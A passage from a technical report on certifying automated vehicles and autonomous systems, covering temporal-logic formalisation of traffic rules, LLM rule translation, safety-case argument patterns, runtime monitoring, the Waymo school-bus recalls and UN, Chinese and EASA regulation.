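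Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of German motorway rules in four steps. They collected the relevant laws and court decisions, then rewrote each rule in precise prose that lawyers could check. Next they defined building blocks such as "in the same lane", and finally they combined these into formulas. With shortened names, their formula for following distance is:

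G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O₍₀,ₜ₎( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⟹ safe_distance )

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G( … ) | At every moment, the following holds |
| same_lane ∧ in_front | The other vehicle is in the car's lane and ahead of it |
| cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) | The other vehicle is cutting in now and was not a moment ago, so it has just started |
| ¬O₍₀,ₜ₎( … ) | This has not happened in the last *t* seconds |
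| ⟹ safe_distance | Then the car is keeping a safe distance |

In words, the car must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in within the last *t* seconds.

The formula shows choices that the wording of the law leaves open. The exception applies only when the other vehicle cuts in, so an automated car that changes lanes itself must have a safe distance as soon as it is behind another vehicle. During the *t* seconds of the exception, this rule sets no minimum distance, so a car two metres from the vehicle ahead would comply with it. A reviewer can see this and ask how long *t* should be, or whether another rule covers those seconds.

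*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. Researchers have since formalised rules for more situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists formalisations of German rules for motorways, dual carriageways and intersections, and of some marine laws.

### FRET: prose with a fixed meaning

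In this method, someone still has to make sure that the sentence the lawyers approve means the same thing as the formula the car's software uses. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes this easier by restricting how people write the sentence. The restricted language is less flexible than ordinary English, but an engineer who can't read temporal logic can still follow it.

A FRET requirement has up to five parts besides the word "shall": the mode in which it applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the timing and the required response. The tool then generates the formula. For the delivery robot that must slow down at blind corners, an engineer could write:

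> whenever corner_distance <= 1 the robot shall immediately satisfy speed <= 0.25

FRET would translate this into a formula meaning that, at every moment, if the corner is within one metre, the speed is no more than 0.25 metres per second. The York guidance recommends sentence templates with a similar structure, but they don't produce a formula.

The timing word changes what the robot is allowed to do. With "eventually" instead of "immediately", the robot could take the corner at full speed and slow down afterwards. With "always", it could never speed up again once it had approached a corner. If the engineer leaves the timing out, FRET defaults to "eventually". FRET also explains each requirement in words and a diagram, which gives the engineer a chance to notice the mistake.

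FRET can pass the formula to software that checks a design or monitors a running system.

### Letting language models translate

Translating rules by hand is slow, and language models are now the most common way to automate it, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). The paper groups work by FRET's developers with older methods that rely on structured English.

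Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rules came from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. The researchers compared three methods and judged the results by hand:

| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first simplified into controlled English, with 19 examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
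| Rules in their original wording, with 19 examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Four-stage prompt, no examples | 15 of 20 | 25% |

The four-stage prompt makes the model identify who must do what, describe the road scene, write the logic and explain it. It corrected four of the original-wording method's mistakes and introduced one new one, but with so few rules, that difference could easily be due to chance.

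An earlier system, TR2MTL, produced similar results. It used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so current models may make far fewer mistakes.

Mistakes in this kind of code are easy to miss because the code still runs. One of Zin and colleagues' rules described a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left, but the original-wording method wrote "and". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They missed that the narrow lane was the reason for the ban. A developer who used the four-stage prompt without expert review would have put five wrong rules into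 the car, with no way of knowing which ones were wrong.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to make driving decisions but leaves the traffic rules out of the prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously. Separate software checks the decisions against formalised rules, including the German rule on following distance. A mistake by the model about the law then need not lead to a violation, as long as the formalised rules are correct.

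### Vague words and missing numbers

Better language models won't solve every problem, because the rules leave out some of the information a car needs. In Zin and colleagues' experiment, the model often turned a phrase about safe distance into a label such as "safe_distance". The label was faithful to the law, but a car can't use it because the model didn't define what distance was safe.

The German distance rule contains another difficult word, "generally". A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles it with two formulas, one that is true only when a car has definitely complied and one that is true only when it has definitely broken the rule. For example, the violation formula might apply only above 10 metres per second and when neither vehicle is part of a convoy. A car that follows too closely in slow traffic might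 then satisfy neither formula. This represents the law faithfully, but a certifier needs a definite result, so someone with the authority has to decide the cases in between.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Formalised rules can also conflict, as when a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid line. With formal methods, engineers can check before building anything whether a system could satisfy all its requirements at once.

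When two rules conflict, someone still has to decide which should give way. Some researchers rank the rules, as *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes. Regulation 157 instead contains an explicit exception. A car may move partly into the next lane to get around an obstacle if it can't make a normal lane change and the manoeuvre doesn't increase the risk to anyone. It should aim to keep the added sideways acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, and it must check the other lane for traffic if it crosses the line by more than a metre. An engineer can test the last two conditions directly, but "doesn't increase the risk" needs further work before it can be tested.

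Each exception takes effort to write, so researchers leave many out. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's intersection rules assume an unobstructed view and exclude pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. The researchers acknowledge these limits. A car that followed only their formulas would stay at a red light even if an officer waved it through.

A car can also obey rules by doing nothing useful. Most formalised traffic rules state what must always be true, and a parked car satisfies nearly all of them. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that prevents collisions by grounding every aircraft. They would require the system to handle a minimum amount of traffic. The German motorway formulas include a rule against impeding traffic by driving too slowly.

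### When the formula gets the wrong facts

The formulas treat the positions and speeds of other vehicles as known. On the road, a car has only its software's estimates, which can be wrong. If the software places the vehicle ahead ten metres too far away, a monitor using the same estimate can report a safe distance when there isn't one.

The logic can hide this kind of error, because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Uber's software in Tempe never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a monitor relying on it would have reported, right up to the impact, that the car was obeying the rule "if a pedestrian is crossing, the car gives way". Inspectors therefore need to evaluate the formulas using independent measurements, such as the recorded position of a dummy on a test track.

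## Arguing that the specific requirements are enough

Passing every test of its specific requirements would show that the hospital shuttle meets them, but not that they are the right ones.

A safety case has to cover both points. It starts from a general claim, for example that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this campus, and works down through the specific requirements to evidence such as test results. Verification supports the claim that the shuttle meets the requirements, and validation supports the claim that meeting them is enough. Developers can start from an *argument pattern*, a reusable outline with blanks to fill in for their own system.

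### Replacing a property with a list

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument patterns at the British safety consultancy Adelard, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They call the patterns templates and intend them to give structure to a safety team's argument. The team still has to do the thinking, rather than just fill in names as in a standard legal will.

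A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is usually too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so the team has to develop it into more precise claims. Adelard found five kinds of step by studying real safety cases. The shuttle examples here are invented:

| Step | What it does | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes part of a claim more precise | "Acceptably safe around pedestrians" becomes a maximum of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from one hazard |
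| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The detector and the radar brake get separate claims |
| Calculation or proof | Derives a value | The detector may miss one pedestrian in two million |
| Substitution | Moves a claim to an equivalent object | Results from the test shuttle apply to the other shuttles of that model |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A test log shows how many pedestrians the detector missed |

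Another template makes the connection between a property and a list of requirements explicit. The team replaces the claim that a system has the property with a claim that it meets the requirements, and adds a *side claim* to justify the replacement. For the shuttle, this could look as follows:

- **Original claim:** the shuttle is acceptably safe around pedestrians.
- **Replacement:** the shuttle meets requirements 1 to 40.
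- **Side claim:** requirements 1 to 40 are well-defined, complete and valid, so they capture what "acceptably safe around pedestrians" means here.

Tests of the shuttle mostly support the replacement claim, but the side claim that the specific requirements are enough needs other evidence. A tool like FRET can help show that the requirements are well-defined, and expert review or trials with people can help show that they are valid. Completeness is harder to show because it depends on the hazard analysis having found every relevant scenario, which nobody can prove for an open street.

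Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims to keep their outline diagrams short, but they say a real safety case would have to state these claims. A reviewer should be suspicious of a finished case that omits them, because forgetting pedestrians when writing the requirements, for example, would undermine the side claim.

### One branch for the delivery robot

York's SACE guidance has a pattern for the whole argument, with the top claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues split this into two claims, one about operation inside the defined operating context and one about operation outside it. To support the first, the team argues that it has mitigated all the hazardous scenarios, because the system satisfies its safe operating concept.

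The pattern then repeats at each level of the design. For each requirement, the team must provide direct evidence, pass the requirement down to the next level, or do both. The team must also argue that the design at that level has no unmanaged dangerous failures.

Small black squares in York's diagrams mark *assurance claim points*, where the team must argue separately that something deserves confidence. One is attached to the description of the operating context and another to the list of hazardous scenarios. Many of York's patterns for autonomous systems are meant to supply these arguments.

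Here is one branch for the robot that delivers packages in a university building, with invented evidence:

| Level of the argument | Claim about the robot |
|---|---|
| Operation inside its context | It is sufficiently safe when delivering packages on the building's three floors |
| Hazardous scenario | It doesn't carry on at full speed towards a blind corner with an object in its path |
| Safe operating concept | Within one metre of a blind corner, it travels at no more than 0.25 metres per second |
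| Perception software | It reports every blind corner at least 2.5 metres ahead |
| Evidence | It did so in 300 test approaches out of 300 |

If the test approaches are representative, 300 successes give 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than about one corner in 100. Whether that is good enough depends on the definition of "sufficiently safe", and the pattern requires a separate argument for that definition.

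The team also has to explain why 2.5 metres is enough. If the team states that it assumed a dry floor, a reviewer can ask whether the cleaners leave the floor wet.

### The Overarching Properties

An international working group, whose ideas NASA, the FAA and companies have been evaluating, tried to reduce certification to three such questions. It called them the *Overarching Properties*:

| Property | What the applicant must show | For the delivery robot |
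|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is the behaviour people want | Slowing down at corners, together with the other requirements, is enough for this building |
| Correctness | The product behaves as specified | The robot does slow to 0.25 metres per second |
| Innocuity | Anything beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect | A maintenance mode can't start while the robot is in a corridor |

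In NASA (2022), Intent requires the defined behaviour to be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior", which is very close to Adelard's side claim. DO-178C deals mostly with Correctness, so the properties give more weight to work that the software standard leaves to others.

The property names can be misleading, because a product with the Correctness property can still do the wrong thing if its specification is wrong. That is a failure of Intent. Daw and Holloway explain that the three names are labels chosen for convenience, and that the meaning comes from the full property statements and eight definitions.

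Applicants can choose how to show that a product has the Overarching Properties. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to do this with a structured argument. Supporters hoped the FAA would eventually accept the properties as a means of compliance. NASA's main explanation of the properties, Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), is not official guidance.

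According to Patmos' *Overarching Properties*, industry responded with confusion and concern when an FAA workshop introduced an early version of the approach in 2016. The concerns were mostly about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save any money. Consistency is the most serious of these for certification, because two inspectors who would agree about an emergency light after using light meters may well disagree about whether an argument for Intent is convincing.

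The working group kept refining the properties, and NASA's timeline lists case studies and pilot projects from 2020 to 2022. Lockheed Martin's aeronautics division has separately piloted a tool called ArcCert, which builds structured arguments while programmers write the software. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* says the tool automates much of the work of gathering evidence and removes the last-minute rush to document everything. Those gains reduce cost and effort, but they don't show that inspectors judge the arguments consistently or that writing the arguments uncovers more hazards.

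### How a safety case can fool its authors

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objected in a 2011 paper that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She proposed that they try to show the system is unsafe instead.

Adelard's method partly does this. Its users look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the robot missed a corner. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the robot's 300 test approaches might all have used corners on the building plan, so they would be poor evidence about a corner made by a bag left beside a desk.

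Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a possible source of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They held two workshops to find defeaters, with people from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Outsiders matter because a team that has overlooked a hazard will probably overlook the matching defeater too. Other ways of reducing bias are outside the templates' scope, so the templates only partly answer Leveson's objection.

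The Nimrod review showed how badly a safety case can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paper exercise.

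Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases". Engineers had also written the Nimrod's safety case too late to change the design much, decades after the aircraft entered service. York's guidance has developers write the safety case alongside the system, when a weak argument can still lead them to add a sensor or lower the speed limit, although starting early won't help a team that has already decided that the system is safe.

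A sceptic could also object that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, but the evidence for relying on standards instead is weak too. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that aviation software has a good safety record, but conclude that little is known about whether the standards for such software "work", or even what that would mean. Engineers who rely on a standard are also making an argument, that software is safe enough because it conforms, but they don't have to write it down, so nobody else can check it for defeaters.

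### Keeping the argument true

A safety case relies on assumptions that can become false when a floor gets wet, traffic changes, or a software update alters how the system behaves. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers often monitor whatever information is available or rely on engineering judgement. They propose challenging the safety case's claims and assumptions instead, and deriving a monitoring requirement from each one that could stop being true. Linking the requirements to the safety case also helps the team justify that it is monitoring enough.

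The robot's dry floor is a good example. The argument assumes that the robot can slow by at least 0.5 metres per second every second, so the robot should measure its deceleration whenever it brakes. If the floor halves the figure, the robot can no longer slow down in time from 1 metre per second after detecting a corner 2.5 metres away. It can from 0.75 metres per second, because with its half-second reaction time it then needs

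(0.75 × 0.5) + (0.75² − 0.25²) ÷ (2 × 0.25) + 1 ≈ 2.4 metres.

The monitoring requirement could therefore be that the robot reduces its top speed to 0.75 metres per second whenever measured deceleration falls below 0.5, and stops if it falls below 0.25. However, the robot can detect a slippery floor only when it brakes, which may be at the corner, so it might need to test its brakes briefly at the start of each corridor.

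In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the system check whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They call this *self-certification*, although the system doesn't issue itself a new certificate. It keeps a *safety model*, which holds the limits and assumptions from the original safety case, and a *self model*, which describes its parts and how they should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can ignore that sensor, change its plans or alert a person.

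In their main example, a drone must send its flight status to its user at least once a second. In temporal logic, this is

G( F₍≤₁₎ send(status, user) ),

where F₍≤₁₎ means "at some point within one second". The self model describes the antenna as working if, and only if, the drone can both send and receive. When the drone detects that the antenna is damaged, a monitor concludes that it can't send, and reports a violation. The drone can then look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

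The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow, because a drone whose antenna isn't working may have lost only the ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues have the drone check for this possibility before deciding what to do. The monitor's mistake is on the safe side here, but it shows that the monitors need checking as much as the system does.

Building the monitors would also take work, because safety cases are long, informal documents. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, and left building and deploying such systems for later. Extracting the limits would require a clearly organised safety case, which is one practical reason to use a standard pattern.

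### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had to deal with an unusually clear requirement. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that in Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus that is showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. The signals, flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side of the bus, warn drivers that children may be crossing the road.

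In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Media reports prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, was collecting video of similar cases. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

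Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the stop signals were still active.

Each requirement was sensible on its own, but the software sometimes prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped. Although the feature already existed, the conflict appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The old test results had depended on an assumption about a different part of the software. A defeater such as "a change to prediction could cause the software to classify the car as blocking the bus" would have been worth writing down.

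Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept driving. Engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all the cars so that they would no longer prioritise moving out of the way over staying stopped. On 2 December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

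By then the Austin district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported the district had documented 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

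The best-documented violation happened in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

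The November fix settled which requirement should take priority, but that doesn't help if the car treats the signals as inactive. The car's safety argument also depended on the remote assistant giving the right answer. The club calls this a safety-related demand on a person (PLT3-1), and it needed its own requirement. For example, the car could stay where it was until two assistants had independently confirmed that the signals were off. The delay would be justified because a wrong "No" could lead to a child's death.

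A monitor that relied on the car's internal model of its surroundings would have missed this violation, as it would have in Tempe, but the cameras on the bus recorded what the signals actually showed.

Koopman, the engineer who worked on UL 4600, doubts that Waymo found the whole cause. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he says that in many of the videos the cars didn't visibly stop or even slow down, which the recall's explanation doesn't cover. He describes the incidents as a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. Waymo had pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, but this is an average, and Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. He also argues that many of the miles behind Waymo's safety record came from earlier versions of the software, and the August release considerably strengthens this objection.

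Koopman's comparison with human drivers is weaker. He compares 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, with a rate of about 1% for Austin's human drivers. But a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. If it met twelve times as many stopped buses, its violation rate per bus would be no worse. Koopman makes a stronger point when he notes that about 98% of people who received a citation did not get a second one that semester, whereas Waymo's cars repeated the violation after a fix.

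On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not make the cars obey the rule reliably. Incidents could still have become several times rarer, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since.

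St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a bus without cameras is much less likely to produce a citation. NHTSA is still examining what caused the incidents after the fix, and the NTSB's preliminary report from March gives no probable cause.

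Koopman proposed putting stopped school buses outside the operating domain until Waymo could show that it had solved the problem. Waymo took that approach with freeways. After problems around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, then updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). Between 1 October and 9 November, the cars had another 11 incidents in closed lanes, without any collisions or injuries.

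California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes, and again because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. For now, Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes is to keep its cars off freeways, a requirement an inspector can check against a map.

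## How regulators divide the work

A regulator wrote the rule that keeps Waymo's cars off California's freeways, but the company itself decided to stay off freeways elsewhere.

Every certification scheme must establish who writes the specific requirements. A regulator can work them out in advance and put them in law. It can accept standards from industry committees, as the FAA does for small aeroplanes. Or it can set only the objective, let each developer propose requirements for its own system, and judge the result. A rule is *prescriptive* if it contains the specific requirement, and *goal-based* if it contains only the objective and leaves the method to whoever must comply.

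Most schemes combine the two. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, for example, include an exact formula for cut-ins but let the manufacturer define acceptable risk.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They come in two versions because the countries involved belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

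Regulation 185 will likely enter into force around 30 January 2027. Under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' entry into force roughly a month away, which is too early for Regulation 185. The global version has no single start date for manufacturers, because each country is expected to begin taking some or all of it into national law or to give notice that it can't (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

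According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on a safety case for the driving system, a *safety management system*, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. The safety management system, which must be audited, is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life.

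### "A competent and careful human driver"

The central requirement is the general objective that the automated system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this comparison was a reasonable foundation but not enough without objective criteria for evaluating it.

The UN working party on automated vehicles has been writing a guidance and interpretation document to help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the text of the regulation beside explanations and examples. For the careful driver, one proposed explanation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makes these points:

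- The driver is a general concept for comparison, whatever technology the vehicle uses.
- Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and allow for differences between countries.
- They can compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine several approaches.
- No single approach is presumed better than the others.
- Manufacturers who use data on a population of drivers should select, process and interpret the data appropriately.

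An engineer still couldn't test a car against this. According to the explanation, the manufacturer should write the missing requirement, and the authority should not favour any particular way of writing it.

The choice of approach can decide the result. Of the two driver models in Regulation 157, one crashed or never braked in seven of the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues replayed, while the other avoided a crash every time. A manufacturer could describe either as its careful driver, and an automated car that failed in those seven situations would look acceptable compared with the first model but dangerous compared with the second. An authority can reject a poor choice only if someone there knows enough about the models to object.

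The rules also require a system to be free from "unreasonable" safety risks. Under guidance proposed by the engineering society SAE, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared operating domain supports that conclusion. The proposal specifies what a manufacturer should measure but doesn't give a frequency at which a risk becomes unreasonable.

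GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* notes that the regulations remain the only authoritative texts, so the guidance can't add requirements of its own. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, perhaps two months after manufacturers can start applying for approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Requirements nobody has to assess

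In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom circulated a paper listing mismatches within Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An assessor who followed only the assessment section could therefore miss some of the regulation's requirements. The United Kingdom asks in the paper whether to align the section, simplify it or remove it.

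Even a definition can be contentious. In May 2026 a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether automated cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and postponed the question. Adding animals to a binding definition could change the meaning of every requirement about road users, whereas UL 4600 mentions them in a list of prompts, where an extra item has little effect.

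Questions in an audit of a company's management system are easy to simplify by asking for less. An early draft of the guidance said a company should develop and maintain its staff's competence through structured training. A later proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would delete that sentence and say that the point focuses on the existence and maintenance of training plans. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a plan exists, but finding out whether staff are competent takes much longer. Training does not guarantee competence, as Uber's operators in Tempe had training that covered jaywalkers before the fatal crash there.

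In-service reporting is meant to catch problems that the audit and the safety case miss. Crashes are too rare to reveal these problems quickly, so the European Commission has been testing measures of near misses on American data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better of the two measures it reported, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means, roughly, that the measure would pick out the crash 88% of the time when given one crash and one stretch of normal driving. It is useful for spotting a trend across a fleet but would be a poor alarm for a single car, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms would be false.

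Consumer Reports wants companies to report the distance their systems drive as well as the crashes. Without the distance, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Koopman's comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in Austin had the same weakness.

### The same rules without an approving authority

In countries that use Regulation 185, an approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, reviews the safety case and can run tests to confirm it before the vehicle goes on sale. The United States has no such step. NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, by investigating defects and ordering recalls. Consumer Reports warned that if NHTSA adopted safety cases without independent assessment, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

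That warning seems right. A goal-based rule gives the developer wide discretion, so somebody competent needs to check how the developer uses it. If nobody does, the company is left to judge its own work.

For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long comment period on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish drafts one topic at a time. Possible topics include safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Waymo and Cruise have had serious trouble with the last three.

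### China's more detailed standard

China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 and announced it on 4 August. It takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its operating domain.

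China's standard starts from nearly the same general objective as the UN rules, a competent and attentive driver. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that its national rules would build on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions".

Much of the detail concerns testing. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, describes a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety documents, and tests by a third party. The UN rules have similar elements, but China's testers will use test scenarios designed for Chinese traffic. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists three companion standards, GB/T 41798, GB/T 44719 and GB/T 47025, that testers must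 follow in closed-course, road and simulation tests. Different laboratories should therefore run much the same tests on different companies' cars.

In April, the law firm Sidley found that the proposal's few quantitative criteria applied largely to Level 3. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) mentions lane-keeping rules derived from Regulation 157, and speed limits tied to how far a vehicle can perceive and how hard it can brake. The requirements for Level 4 were much shorter and more general.

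An invented example shows why a speed limit of this kind is practical. Suppose a car can reliably detect a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. To stop in time, its speed *v* must satisfy

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 5) ≤ 80,

which gives about 25.9 metres per second, or 93 km/h. If fog cuts the detection distance to 40 metres, the limit falls to about 64 km/h. The rule is the same for every manufacturer, yet each car gets its own number, and a better sensor earns a higher speed.

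The proposal gave the fewest numbers for vehicles with no human to fall back on. This is awkward but understandable, because regulators have had years of experience with lane-keeping on motorways. A Level 4 vehicle might be a taxi, a bus or a lorry in almost any setting, and a number that suits one may not suit the others.

### Where the car should stop

The Chinese standard is more specific about what a vehicle should do when it can't continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 car should aim to stop safely at the roadside without blocking traffic, and it must be able to change lanes to get there. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop in its own lane. It must turn on its hazard lights and must not prevent the driver from intervening, and nobody can reactivate the system until the vehicle has been switched off and on again. A Level 4 vehicle has similar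 options, depending on how severe the failure is, and can also look for a safe area.

A tester can check almost all of this on a closed course. But Cruise's taxi in San Francisco was also pulling over to the roadside. As summarised, the Chinese rule allows a vehicle to stop in its lane because of a failure in the vehicle, which doesn't include a person trapped underneath. A manufacturer would need a further requirement for that case, either from elsewhere in the standard or from its own hazard analysis.

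Chinese regulators may soon prescribe more. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running guide whose author compiled it with the help of language models and advises readers to check it against the official texts, lists a draft standard for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. A proposed revision of the road traffic law would require vehicles to pass such a test before entering the market. If both are adopted, a Chinese standards committee will have to make choices that bind every manufacturer, like those Maierhofer and colleagues made for German motorways, such as how many seconds a car may take to restore a safe distance after another car cuts in.

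### Aviation: general specifications first

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It proposes generic specifications for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA plans to apply this material to each aviation domain later, so that the rules for aircraft design, air traffic management and other domains all refer to it.

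EASA's reason for working in this order is partly legal. Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aviation, but EU lawmakers have to take them into account when they write aviation rules. A common core is a convenient way to do this once.

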